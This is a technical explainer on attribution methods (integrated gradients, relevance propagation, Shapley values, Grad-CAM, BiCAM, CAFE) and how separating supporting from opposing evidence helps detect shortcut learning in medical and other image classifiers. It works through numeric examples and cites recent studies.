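# Separating evidence for, against and neither in neural classifiers to detect reliance on shortcuts

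## Evidence for, against and neither, and what a shortcut is

A neural classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a medical scan, to one of several classes, such as malignant and benign. It learns to do this from labelled examples. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until most of its answers match the labels. The trained classifier can be accurate even if its developers don't know which properties of the images it uses. Some of those properties may have nothing to do with disease, such as a ruler beside a mole, the noise pattern of one hospital's machine, or the way a clinic compresses its files. Explanation methods try to identify what an answer depends on. One family of these methods distinguishes between what raised the classifier's output, what lowered it, and what made no difference.

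### Scores and probabilities

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum over all classes. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. If z is the first class's score minus the second's, the probability of the first class simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This probability is 0.5 when z is 0 and higher when z is positive.

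Methods that separate evidence mostly work on the score, because influences can be added together on the score but not on the probability. Adding 1.2 to a score of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.77, but adding 1.2 to a score of 3 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.985. The choice of score also matters, because a feature that adds the same amount to the scores of both classes leaves the probability unchanged. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026), a method for explaining medical image classifiers, therefore separates evidence, which belongs to one class, from the margin, which is the difference in evidence between two classes.

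### A linear example

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Each product is that feature's contribution, so calculating the score also gives the contributions. For example, a hypothetical linear classifier could score a lesion in a scan for malignancy from the lesion's texture, the clarity of its margin, a faint trace left by the scanner, and the background.

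| | First machine | Trace removed | Second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion texture | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Clear margin | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Scanner trace | +1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Score** | **1.2** | **0** | **−1.2** |
| **Probability of malignancy** | **0.77** | **0.50** | **0.23** |

Supporting evidence raises the score relative to a stated comparison, and opposing evidence lowers it. The comparison here is a scan in which every feature is zero, and its score is the constant, −0.5. On the first machine, the supporting evidence comes to 3.2 and the opposing evidence to −1.5. The background is a residual because it neither raises nor lowers the score.

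A feature's contribution depends on what the scan is compared with. It equals the feature's weight times the difference between its value in the scan and its value in the comparison. The first machine's trace contributes +1.2 compared with no trace, +2.4 compared with the second machine's trace, and 0 compared with another scan from the same machine. All three are correct answers to different questions, and readers have to guess which question an explanation answers if it doesn't state its comparison.

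The case in the last column of the table is easy to overlook. The patient and the lesion are the same, but the second machine's trace lowers the probability to 0.23. Someone who looked only for supporting evidence in that scan would find only the lesion's texture and conclude that the classifier attends to the right thing. Attribution maps, which give each region of an image a number for its influence on the score, can miss opposing evidence by design. In the formula that *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) gives for LayerCAM, a common kind of map, the last step sets every negative value to zero.

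Some shortcuts in real data act as evidence against a class. A public archive of skin images contains coloured patches, small calibration charts next to the lesion, in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, trained a standard image network on this archive and then pasted patches into 361 test images of malignant lesions. In 69.5% of these images the patch changed a correct malignant call to a benign one, so the network's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it catches, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same area with artificial skin caused no comparable fall, so the drop came from the patch and not from the loss of what it covered. When the researchers painted skin over the patches in benign images, the probability of malignancy rose in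 99.7% of them, but only 21.1% crossed the threshold for a malignant call, so the network could still classify most of these images as benign without the patch.

Nauta and colleagues also retrained the network on images from which they had erased the patches. Pasted patches still cut this second network's sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, although it could not have learned to associate patches with the benign class. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar object itself disturbs the prediction. If so, some of the first network's drop in sensitivity has the same cause, and the difference between the two drops is a better measure of the learned shortcut than the larger drop alone.

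### Three things called a residual

A residual is what remains after a method removes the supporting and opposing parts. Methods differ in what they remove, so their residuals differ too. Three of these residuals are relevant here.

The **ignored part** is content of the image, or of the features a network computes from it, that does not change the score. The background in the table is an example. A total of zero does not prove that content is ignored. With the trace removed, the score in the table is exactly 0 because 1.5 of opposition and the constant cancel 2.0 of support. The same cancellation can happen within a single image region when half its content raises the score and half lowers it.

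The **unexplained share** is the part of a network's internal variation that remains after accounting for a list of named concepts, such as age, sex and scanner, and for the outcome that the network predicts. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance at each layer into one share per concept, one for the outcome, and this remainder, which together add up to one. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and age itself left about 22% of the variance of the final prediction unexplained. Because this remainder is variation in the prediction itself, there is no reason to think that the network ignores it. It may contain a shortcut missing from the list, or a listed concept in a form that a linear method cannot capture.

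The **vanishing response** arises in methods that compare two inputs which differ in one factor, such as an object in front of two backgrounds. *DECAF* (You, 2026) reveals both inputs step by step from a blank state and records the difference between their scores at each step. Suppose the difference is 0.9 when half of each image is visible and 0.01 at the end. The change of background has almost no effect on the final answer, but the model did react to it on the way. *DECAF* calls this reaction fragility. It is neither supporting nor opposing, because there is almost no final effect to compare it with.

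The word "residual" has other uses. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) splits a difference between scores into contributions from concepts and a residual that no concept explains. This residual resembles the unexplained share, but it is part of a score rather than of variance. Huang and colleagues write that their decomposition has "no residual", meaning that the parts of a class score, together with a constant, add up to it exactly. The sum can be exact even if one of the parts is mislabeled. Their method also has a "descriptor residual", a summary of general context that is passed only to the component that generates edited images and is not used in the diagnosis.

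### Shortcuts, confounds and acquisition signals

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. In their review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) use the term shortcut learning for cases where a model relies on such a cue and fails once the cue disappears, reverses or changes with the setting. They distinguish this from a spurious correlation, which can exist in the data without any model using it. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, formally defines an attribute a and a label y as spuriously correlated if, in the training data, the probability of y given a differs from the overall probability of y. A trained model may exploit only some of these correlations. The inequality alone also holds for the texture of a malignant lesion, which is a valid reason for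 a diagnosis, so deciding whether a cue is a shortcut requires a judgement about the task that the training data cannot supply.

A confound is a variable, such as hospital or scanner, that is linked to both the image and the label. Suppose a ward X-rays 100 patients with a portable machine and 80 of them have pneumonia, while an outpatient clinic X-rays 100 with a fixed machine and 20 have it. A classifier that recognised only the machine would be right for 160 of the 200 patients without using any information about their lungs. At a hospital where pneumonia is equally common among patients X-rayed on either machine, it would do no better than chance.

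The classifier can use the confound only if the machine leaves a trace in the image. An acquisition signal is a trace of how, where or with what machine the image was taken. In the example, the ward is the confound and the grain of the portable machine's images is the acquisition signal. The grain becomes a shortcut because it predicts pneumonia in these data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the acquisition site of chest X-rays and the manufacturer of MRI scanners as documented cases. It also notes that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which human experts see no sign of it. Looking through the images therefore cannot rule out a shortcut.

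Many shortcuts come from something other than how the image was acquired, such as treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and the drain is visible on later X-rays. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.85 when all the positive test cases had drains and 0.77 when none did. The gap is consistent with the network relying on drains, although patients with and without drains can differ in other ways.

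The vocabulary is unsettled. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues complain that work on the same problem goes under "artifacts", "bias" and "hidden stratification", and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders". Using "confounder" for the cue itself blurs a useful distinction between the trace in the image and the variable behind it, such as the hospital ward. Erasing the trace does not remove the link between ward and illness. Phuntsho and colleagues point out that scanner, hospital and protocol can also go along with real differences in disease severity or lesion visibility, so a method that removes all such variation may remove medical information too.

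In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) tested how much acquisition signals alone reveal about the labels in a popular collection of children's chest X-rays, labelled normal or pneumonia. They trained a predictor made of many small decision trees on file properties, without any pixels: image dimensions, proportions, file size, bytes per pixel, colour mode and JPEG compression tables. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ill cases and the share of normal cases that a predictor gets right, for which guessing gives 0.5. The predictor reached 0.992 within the training pool, with each fifth of the images held out in turn, and 0.496 on the collection's official test set.

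Most likely, somebody stored or processed the two groups of training images differently, and the test images do not share the difference. Some published studies merge the whole collection and split it again at random. Images with the same file signature then end up in both the new training and test sets, so a classifier that relies on the signature will appear highly accurate.

Vangala and colleagues note that their experiment does not prove that any neural network uses this shortcut. A network receives pixels, not file headers, so it could use the shortcut only if the compression or the original size had some visible effect on the image. Their own image networks give mixed evidence. On the official test set, where the file properties are useless, eight pretrained networks reached AUROCs between 0.893 and 0.974, so they must have learned something that carries over. But they also labelled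 between 33% and 44% of the normal test images as pneumonia, while missing less than 4% of the pneumonia images. A network that had learned to treat a storage trace in the normal training images as evidence against pneumonia would make these errors once the trace was gone. A network could also make them if the normal test images differed from the training ones for some other reason. The normal images do differ more between the training pool and the test set than the pneumonia images do, but the reason cannot be determined from the published records.

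### Encoded is not the same as relied on

The usual way to look for a signal inside a network is to train a probe, a small second classifier that predicts, say, the hospital from the network's internal features. If the probe succeeds, the signal is encoded. The signal is *relied on*, which is a stronger condition, if changing it changes the network's prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, notes that features can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses.

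For example, suppose a network with a linear output computes two internal features, one for lesion texture and one for the scanner, and its score is 2 times the first plus 0 times the second. A probe can identify the scanner from the second feature without error, but changing the scanner does not change the score. The encoded scanner information therefore belongs to the ignored part for this score.

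In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities on 230,697 chest X-rays. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they tested how well a probe could read it from the features of pretrained networks. They then subtracted the part of the features that the characteristic predicts linearly, retrained a classifier for ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and recorded how far its AUROC fell. Probes read the patient's sex best, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018.

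These figures measure only linear use. After the subtraction, a more flexible probe could still predict sex with a score of 0.97, and a more flexible classifier might use what remained. Because the researchers retrained the classifier each time, a small loss shows that a classifier can do without the signal, but does not quite show that the original classifier gave it no weight. Even so, sex would rank first among possible shortcuts by readability alone, but ranks near the bottom on this test.

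Probes can also mislead because of correlations in the audit data. Rane and colleagues trained a skin cancer network on images without an artificial artefact, the outline of a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned it as a shortcut. They then audited the network on images in which the artefact accompanied melanoma increasingly often. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the artefact still rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total importance across all concepts.

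It is also an error to conclude from a failed probe that a network does not rely on a signal. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image networks that count objects, some middle-layer features influence the output although a probe reads little from them. It also reports final-layer features from which a probe reads the count accurately, although they have no causal influence on the output. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) called it unclear how to establish whether a network uses information about race and sex. Phuntsho and colleagues, who contrast "cue encoding" with "cue reliance", ask for interventions that change the suspected cue, keep the medical content, and check whether the prediction changes. Tests of reliance on a scanner follow this pattern.

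### Why a network has no ready-made list

In a linear classifier, one can read each feature's contribution directly. This is no longer possible in a neural network, which passes its input through many layers and after most of them applies a step such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, suppose one internal unit adds 2 for texture and 1 for the scanner trace, subtracts a constant 2, and applies the ReLU. Its output is 1. Removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so each appears to account for all of it, and the two apparent contributions add up to 2, twice the actual output.

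Opposing influences are even harder to trace. If a unit receives 3 in support and 5 in opposition, the ReLU returns 0, as if it had received nothing. To preserve this information, Zimmermann and Loho use the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b to carry positive and negative influences through the network as two separate streams whose difference always equals the original output. Their split is exact but not unique, since adding the same amount to both streams leaves the difference unchanged. Every method that divides a network's score into supporting and opposing evidence has to make a similar choice about what comparison to use, which units to credit, or how to share credit for what several features produce together.

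## Signed maps of which image regions raise or lower a score

A signed attribution map assigns positive numbers to the image regions that raised the score relative to a baseline input, such as a black image, and negative numbers to those that lowered it. Suppose an image scores 4.0 for "malignant" and the baseline scores 1.0. The map divides the difference of 3.0 among the regions, so it might assign +5.0 to the lesion and −2.0 to the skin around it. Different methods divide this difference in different ways.

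### Integrated gradients, relevance propagation and Shapley values

The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. It describes only images very close to the one under examination, while a black baseline is far away. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by collecting gradients along the whole way. It turns the baseline into the image in a straight line, by mixing in more and more of the image. For an image x, a baseline x′ and a score F, the contribution of pixel i is

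IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0, the baseline, to 1, the full image. The integral is the average gradient along the way, and the factor in front is the distance that the pixel travels. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. The contributions follow a rule called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness holds because gradient times distance gives the change in the score at each small step, and these changes add up to the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a contribution. For example, a region with a contribution of −2.0 accounts for a two-point drop in the score.

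The unit in the earlier example adds 2 for texture and 1 for a scanner trace, subtracts 2, and applies the ReLU, so its output is 1. At a fraction α of the path from a baseline of zero, the two features together add 3α. The unit therefore stays off until α reaches 2/3, and only the last third of the path contributes to the attributions. Texture receives 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 and the trace receives 0.33, which add up to the output.

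Mathematicians have derived integrated gradients from several lists of axioms. One axiom requires a contribution of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. Another, implementation invariance, requires identical maps for two networks that compute the same function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each derivation fixes the path and the class of permitted methods in advance. A different path from the same baseline can give different contributions with the same total, so the derivations do not show that integrated gradients is the only correct method.

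Layer-wise relevance propagation, from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), passes the class score backwards through the network one layer at a time, rather than following a path between two images. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel relevances add up to the score itself rather than to a difference from a baseline. The map depends on both the propagation rule and how the network computes the score. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have different maps. A common variant of the rule multiplies the relevance that travels along positive weights by α and subtracts β times the relevance that travels along negative weights, with α − β = 1. With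 α = 1 and β = 0, a positive score produces no negative relevance in a network with ReLU units, whatever the image contains.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method switches features one by one from their baseline values to their actual values and records how much each switch changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Shapley values are complete, like integrated gradients, but the method changes each feature in a single step, while integrated gradients increases all of them together. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so for images researchers have to estimate the values from samples or train a second network to predict them. The two methods can disagree even on simple functions. For x₁²x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients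 gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, in proportion to their exponents, while Shapley values give each input 1/2.

The unit with texture and scanner trace illustrates how much the choice of method matters:

| Method | Texture | Scanner trace | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each feature alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient at the image times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
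| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last three rows all account for the output of 1, but the share attributed to the scanner trace is either a third or a half, depending on the row.

### How the baseline changes the sign

Changing the baseline can turn evidence for a class into evidence against it, even when the network, image and score stay the same. Suppose the class score is F = 2x, where x is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A pixel with brightness 0.4 contributes 2 × (0.4 − 0) = +0.8 relative to a black baseline and 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2 relative to a white one.

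With a black baseline, integrated gradients also assigns zero contribution to every black pixel in the image, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero there. The method would therefore assign nothing to a black frame around a picture, even if the network relied on the frame entirely.

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a baseline for microscope slides of tissue. The classifier cuts a slide into patches and converts each patch into a list of features. A list of zeros does not represent "no tissue", and may represent something unintended. The average over the dataset leans towards the more common class, and random patches can come from the same class as the slide. The paper therefore takes its baseline from the opposite class, so it compares a slide with a tumour with patches from slides without one.

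This baseline is suited to finding whatever separates the two classes, including a shortcut. If the tumour slides came from one scanner and the other slides from another, the contributions would include the difference between the scanners. Isolating the disease would require a baseline from healthy tissue imaged on the same scanner as the tumour slides.

However, the method of Vu and colleagues divides the squared distance between the slide's scores and the baseline's, rather than a class score. A tumour score 2 points above the baseline and one 2 points below it both give a squared distance of 4. A positive value in this map means that a patch moved the scores away from the baseline in either direction, so it isn't supporting evidence for a tumour in the sense used here.

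### How the comparison class changes the sign

Evidence for class A is also different from evidence for A over B. Suppose the fur in a photograph adds 2 to the score for "cougar" and 3 to the score for "lynx". The fur is evidence for "cougar", but it is evidence against "cougar" over "lynx" because it raises the "lynx" score by 1 point more.

The softmax builds this comparison into a map of the probability. If both scores start at 0, the fur raises the "cougar" score but lowers the probability of "cougar" from 0.50 to 0.27, so it is positive on a map of the score and negative on a map of the probability. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a feature a "weak positive contributor" and proves that its contribution to the probability is negative. A map can therefore be correct even if it marks a patch in the middle of the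 right object as negative.

Most maps explain the score of a single class. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that this is a main reason why so many maps highlight relevant and irrelevant regions alike. A region that raises the scores of every class appears in the map of each one, although it does nothing to decide between them. Their remedy makes the classes compete at each pixel. It works with existing methods and has three steps, which the first version of the paper, *Now you see me!*, sets out:

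1. Compute an ordinary attribution map for each class in a chosen set.
2. At each pixel, apply a softmax to the values from the different maps, which gives each class a share of that pixel.
3. Multiply the original map by the shares of the class in question, and delete every pixel where its share is not at least 0.01 above an equal split.

With four classes, a pixel that supports all of them equally gives each a share of 0.25, and the last step removes it. A pixel that supports two similar classes more than the other two can remain in the maps of both. Subtracting one of those maps from the other would remove it.

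To test the maps, Walter and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how much of each class's map fell on the correct photograph. With ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, competition between classes raised this share from 0.42 to 0.58 for integrated gradients and from 0.35 to 0.89 for guided backpropagation, a method that lets only positive gradients through. The comparison set was the four classes in the grid, so the method was given the alternatives that were present. On ordinary photographs with several objects, the average gain was only 0.04. On a vision transformer, some maps did slightly worse in a test that reveals image regions in the order the map ranks them. The later version of the paper extends the comparison to 18 attribution methods and seven architectures and reports improvements of up to a factor of two.

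The usual score for such grids leaves out negative attribution. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) defines the score as the positive attribution in the correct cell divided by all the positive attribution in the grid. The same paper describes a grid with photographs of two different dogs, in which features of one dog influence the network's score for the other. A map that gives positive values to the "wrong" dog gets a lower grid score, although it may describe the network correctly.

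### Opposed influences that cancel

A signed map can miss influences that cancel each other out. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) outputs 0 when both inputs are 3. Without x₂ the output would be 3, so x₁ adds 3 and x₂ removes it. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives both inputs 0, because they rise together along the path and the ReLU's input stays at 0, where its slope is 0 by the usual convention. Shapley values show half of each influence, +1.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂, because they average over the order in which the inputs are added. If x₁ comes first, it adds 3 and x₂ then removes 3, but if x₂ comes first, neither has any effect.

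*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a unit for the risk of a heart attack. Chest pain raises the risk, but pain that gets worse with breathing makes a cardiac cause less likely. When a patient has both, the two cancel and the unit's output is 0. Gradient-based methods then give both symptoms zero importance, as they would if neither affected the unit. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts in 49% of the neurons, on average, in the simple networks they examined.

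Cancellation might also explain why integrated gradients failed on a large image network. Cai and colleagues found that the method identified relevant pixels well in ResNet-50, but hardly better than chance in a Swin transformer. They suggest that much of the path may cross a region where the score barely responds, or that opposed influences may cancel along it, as they do for (x₁ − x₂)² when both inputs go from 0 to 1 together. Adding noise to the images along the path, which makes the inputs change by different amounts, restored the method's performance. This is consistent with cancellation but does not rule out the other explanation.

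A shortcut can receive a contribution of zero on one image and still affect the score on another. For example, a scanner trace that exactly offsets a lesion's texture can receive zero, but it would have its full effect on a scan without that texture.

### Keeping the two sides apart

Dejl and colleagues designed Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE) to give each feature two non-negative scores, one for its positive influence and one for its negative influence. It was an early attempt to separate the two systematically, although a 2017 variant of DeepLIFT had already partly recovered conflicts between them.

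The method carries these two numbers forward through the network. A positive weight keeps the sign of each, and a negative weight swaps them. At each activation function, CAFE computes the effect of the combined inputs on the output, as well as the effects that the positive inputs and the negative inputs would have had on their own. A setting c between 0 and 1 determines how much the cancelled effects count. For max(0, x₁ − x₂) with both inputs at 3, c = 1 gives 3 in support and 3 in opposition, c = 0.5 gives 1.5 on each side, and c = 0 gives 0 on each side. A backward pass then distributes the totals over the input features and the network's constants. For every value of c, support minus opposition equals the change in the output, so completeness still holds.

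The user thus partly decides how much conflict a CAFE map shows. In artificial data with known conflicts, c = 1 gave the most accurate values. On seven real datasets of patient records, credit histories and similar tables, c = 0.5 was generally better at predicting how the output reacts to altered inputs. Its error was 11.9 on one set of credit data, against 13.8 for integrated gradients, and 2.16 against 2.25 on a set of medical records. These tests used tables, not images. In a separate, preliminary experiment that included images, Dejl and colleagues found that conflict within a network was high when a familiar correlation between features changed, as happens when a shortcut and the real sign of disease point to opposite diagnoses. Conflict stayed low when the images showed unfamiliar kinds of content.

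Attribution Equilibrium keeps evidence for and against separate in image networks, but it changes what a negative value means. Nam and Lee (2022) presented the first version in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, which addresses a problem with relevance propagation. In a picture of a dog and a cat, the relevance sent along positive weights and the relevance sent along negative weights both end up on the most active neurons, so subtracting one from the other erases much of the difference between the animals. Nam and Lee instead compute a first signed map near the end of the network and scale its positive and negative parts to the same total. They then send the two parts backwards separately, using the absolute values of the weights. A setting γ between 1 and 2 determines how much extra weight the positive part receives.

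At each layer, the method also assigns negative relevance to inactive neurons and subtracts a constant from the active ones, which turns values near zero negative. This makes the maps very concentrated. On a standard set of photographs, 12.5% of the pixels were positive, compared with 69.8% for Grad-CAM, and the highest value fell on the right object about equally often (87.8% and 86.6% of cases). However, ignored background and evidence against the class both come out negative, so they get the same colour. The method also makes positive and negative relevance equal at the start, so their sizes can't show which was stronger in the network. The published version, *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation With Attribution Equilibrium* (2025), keeps this design and describes it as balancing positive and negative relevance.

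### Why Grad-CAM drops opposing evidence, and how BiCAM restores it

Grad-CAM is one of the most widely used attribution methods for images. It works on feature maps, the grids of numbers in which a convolutional network records where it found each of its learned patterns. For each feature map Aₖ, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions, which gives a weight αₖ. As the short paper *Grad-CAM* (2016) defines it, the result is

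L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The final ReLU discards the opposing evidence because the method is meant to locate the object that belongs to a class. The full-length paper, also titled *Grad-CAM* (2016), interprets negative values as a sign of confusion between several classes in the picture. When the researchers left out the ReLU, the error in locating objects rose by 15.3%. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some implementations go further and discard negative gradients before computing the weights, but still call the result Grad-CAM.

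Grad-CAM shows only the regions that raise a class's score, which helps to locate an object but can hide shortcuts from an auditor. The coloured patches in the skin archive lowered the score for malignancy, so a Grad-CAM map for "malignant" would leave them blank. A map for "benign" could reveal them, but only if the auditor thought to make one.

BiCAM, from *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026), leaves out the ReLU. It explains vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and collect information from them in a summary vector used for classification. Attention is the amount that the summary takes from each patch. In each layer after the first third, BiCAM multiplies the patch's attention by the content the patch supplies and by the gradient of the class score with respect to the summary. It then adds up the results over the layers, keeping their signs. In a photograph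 of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse.

Su and Luo measured the overlap between the maps and outlines of the objects by dividing the shared area by the combined area. In one collection with several objects per photograph, the positive part of the map had an overlap of 0.37 with the target, compared with 0.36 for the best earlier method. The negative part had an overlap of 0.26 with the other objects, but only 0.11 in a second collection. They also removed patches in order of their map values, both from the highest down and from the lowest up, and BiCAM predicted the effect on accuracy somewhat better than its competitors. Removing patches from the lowest value up takes out the most negative ones first, so this result is also evidence about the negative part of the map.

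A negative value has a narrower meaning in BiCAM than in integrated gradients. BiCAM has no baseline, and its values do not add up to a difference between two scores. The sign indicates which way the score would move after a tiny change. Su and Luo state that it does not describe what would happen if the patch were absent. A zebra coloured blue on the map therefore does not show that the score for "tusker" would rise without the zebra. Testing that requires removing the zebra and running the network again.

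### How signs distort tests that remove features and retrain

Researchers often test a map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and checking whether the network's accuracy collapses. A collapse doesn't prove that those pixels were important, because an image with holes is unlike the training images and the network might fail for that reason alone. A test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids this problem by deleting the highest-ranked pixels from all images, training a new network on what is left, and measuring its accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should be low because the remaining pixels contain little to learn from. When its inventors applied the test in 2019, many popular methods seemed no better than choosing pixels at random.

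Cai and colleagues attribute much of this result to how ROAR handles signs. ROAR deletes pixels in order from the most positive value to the most negative, so strongly negative pixels, which are often highly informative, stay in the image until the end. For example, if only the most dog-like pixels remain in every cat picture and only the most cat-like pixels in every dog picture, a new network can learn that dog-like remnants mean "cat" and reach a high accuracy. The map then scores poorly on the test, even though it correctly separated the evidence for the label from the evidence against it.

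The researchers reproduced the odd result on three small image collections. With 90% of the pixels removed, all three gradient-based methods they tested, including integrated gradients, did worse than random deletion under ROAR. The researchers then tried two other deletion orders. One deletes the pixels with the largest values regardless of sign, which removes both kinds of evidence. The other keeps the most positive pixels and deletes the rest, so a good map should lead to high accuracy. Integrated gradients came first on all three collections under this second order. Instead of retraining the whole network, the researchers also adjusted its last layer, which was about 100 times faster and kept the test closer to the network being examined.

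One argument for the new tests is that they rank the methods as theory predicts, with integrated gradients ahead of the plain gradient. A comparison with a known correct answer, such as a [shortcut planted in the training images](#), would be stronger evidence.

### Exact evidence maps for quantum and optical classifiers

For one kind of classifier, the score can be divided into contributions without approximation. *Seeing Why* (Tongloy and Jomtarak, 2026) presents image classifiers built for quantum chips and, in simulation, for arrangements of lenses. The image is encoded as amplitudes, the wave heights of a quantum state or of light. The device transforms these amplitudes linearly, and the detector measures their squares. The probability of a class is therefore a quadratic function of the amplitudes when the amount of light that arrives is held fixed. For such functions, integrated gradients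 from a zero baseline and Shapley values agree exactly.

For example, the function (x₁ − x₂)² equals 4 when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and both methods assign +6 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. In the classifiers, the contributions add up to the measured probability of a class minus the probability it would get from an input with no information, which is about 0.1 with ten classes. Effects can still cancel even though the sum is exact, since both contributions in the example are zero when x₁ = x₂.

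This result does not apply to ordinary neural networks, because they have nonlinear steps between their layers. The restriction also lowers accuracy. On photographs from ten classes, the lens design reached 72.3% in simulation and the quantum design 54.9%, while a small convolutional network reached 85.4%.

The signs in these maps match the classifier's behaviour. When Tongloy and Jomtarak removed the 5% of pixels with the strongest evidence for the true class, the accuracy of one lens model fell from 73.0% to 8.7%. When they removed the 5% with the strongest evidence against it, accuracy rose to 97.3%. This confirms that the negative pixels were making the model less likely to choose the correct class, but it can't be used to improve a classifier because choosing which pixels to remove requires the correct label.

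The maps also exposed a shortcut in a quantum model, where the evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge of the picture. The leopard photographs had a dark frame, with an average brightness of 50 in the top row, compared with 88 one row lower and 150 in the top row of the other classes. A median of 89% of the net evidence for "leopard" lay in a two-pixel-wide border that covers 23% of the picture. The encoding helped make this visible because it first subtracts each picture's average colour, so a dark frame becomes a strong negative amplitude instead of a value near zero.

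Tongloy and Jomtarak then filled the ring with each picture's average colour. Accuracy on leopards fell to 10%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%. This is further evidence, beyond the map, that the model relied on the border to recognise leopards. Leopards make up 30 of the 300 test pictures, so they can account for at most 9 of the 15 lost percentage points. The rest must come from other classes, either because their borders also held useful evidence or because the blank ring disturbed the model. Blanking an equally large area elsewhere would help to distinguish these explanations.

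The researchers trimmed 4% from every side of the pictures to remove the frame, then retrained the model with random crops. The ring's median share of the leopard evidence fell to 0.17, below its share of the area, and the evidence moved to the animals' bodies and legs. They had found the frame and chosen the trim using the same test pictures, so they describe their later accuracy figures as exploratory. But the training pictures show the same dark frame, and in those pictures the ring held a median of 0.98 of the net evidence for "leopard".

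## Splitting a trained network into a supporting and an opposing part

Signed maps divide the score among image regions, but influences that cancel inside the network can disappear from them. Zimmermann and Loho (CVPR 2026) instead rewrite the network itself, turning a trained ReLU network f into a difference g − h. Neither g nor h decreases when an input increases, and g − h equals the original score for every image. Two other studies from 2026 leave the network unchanged and separate the hidden units that raise the score from those that lower it. None of the three studies tested its method on a known shortcut.

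### One layer as two streams

The ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so only negative weights can make the network's output fall. The construction removes them by writing every value in the network as a difference p − n and carrying p and n along separately. It splits the weights W of a layer into W⁺, which contains the positive weights, and W⁻, which contains the sizes of the negative ones, so that W = W⁺ − W⁻. Multiplying out gives

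(W⁺ − W⁻)(p − n) = (W⁺p + W⁻n) − (W⁻p + W⁺n)

The first bracket is the new p and the second is the new n. A negative weight no longer subtracts anything. Instead, it moves a value into the other stream. For the ReLU, the construction uses

max(0, p − n) = max(p, n) − n

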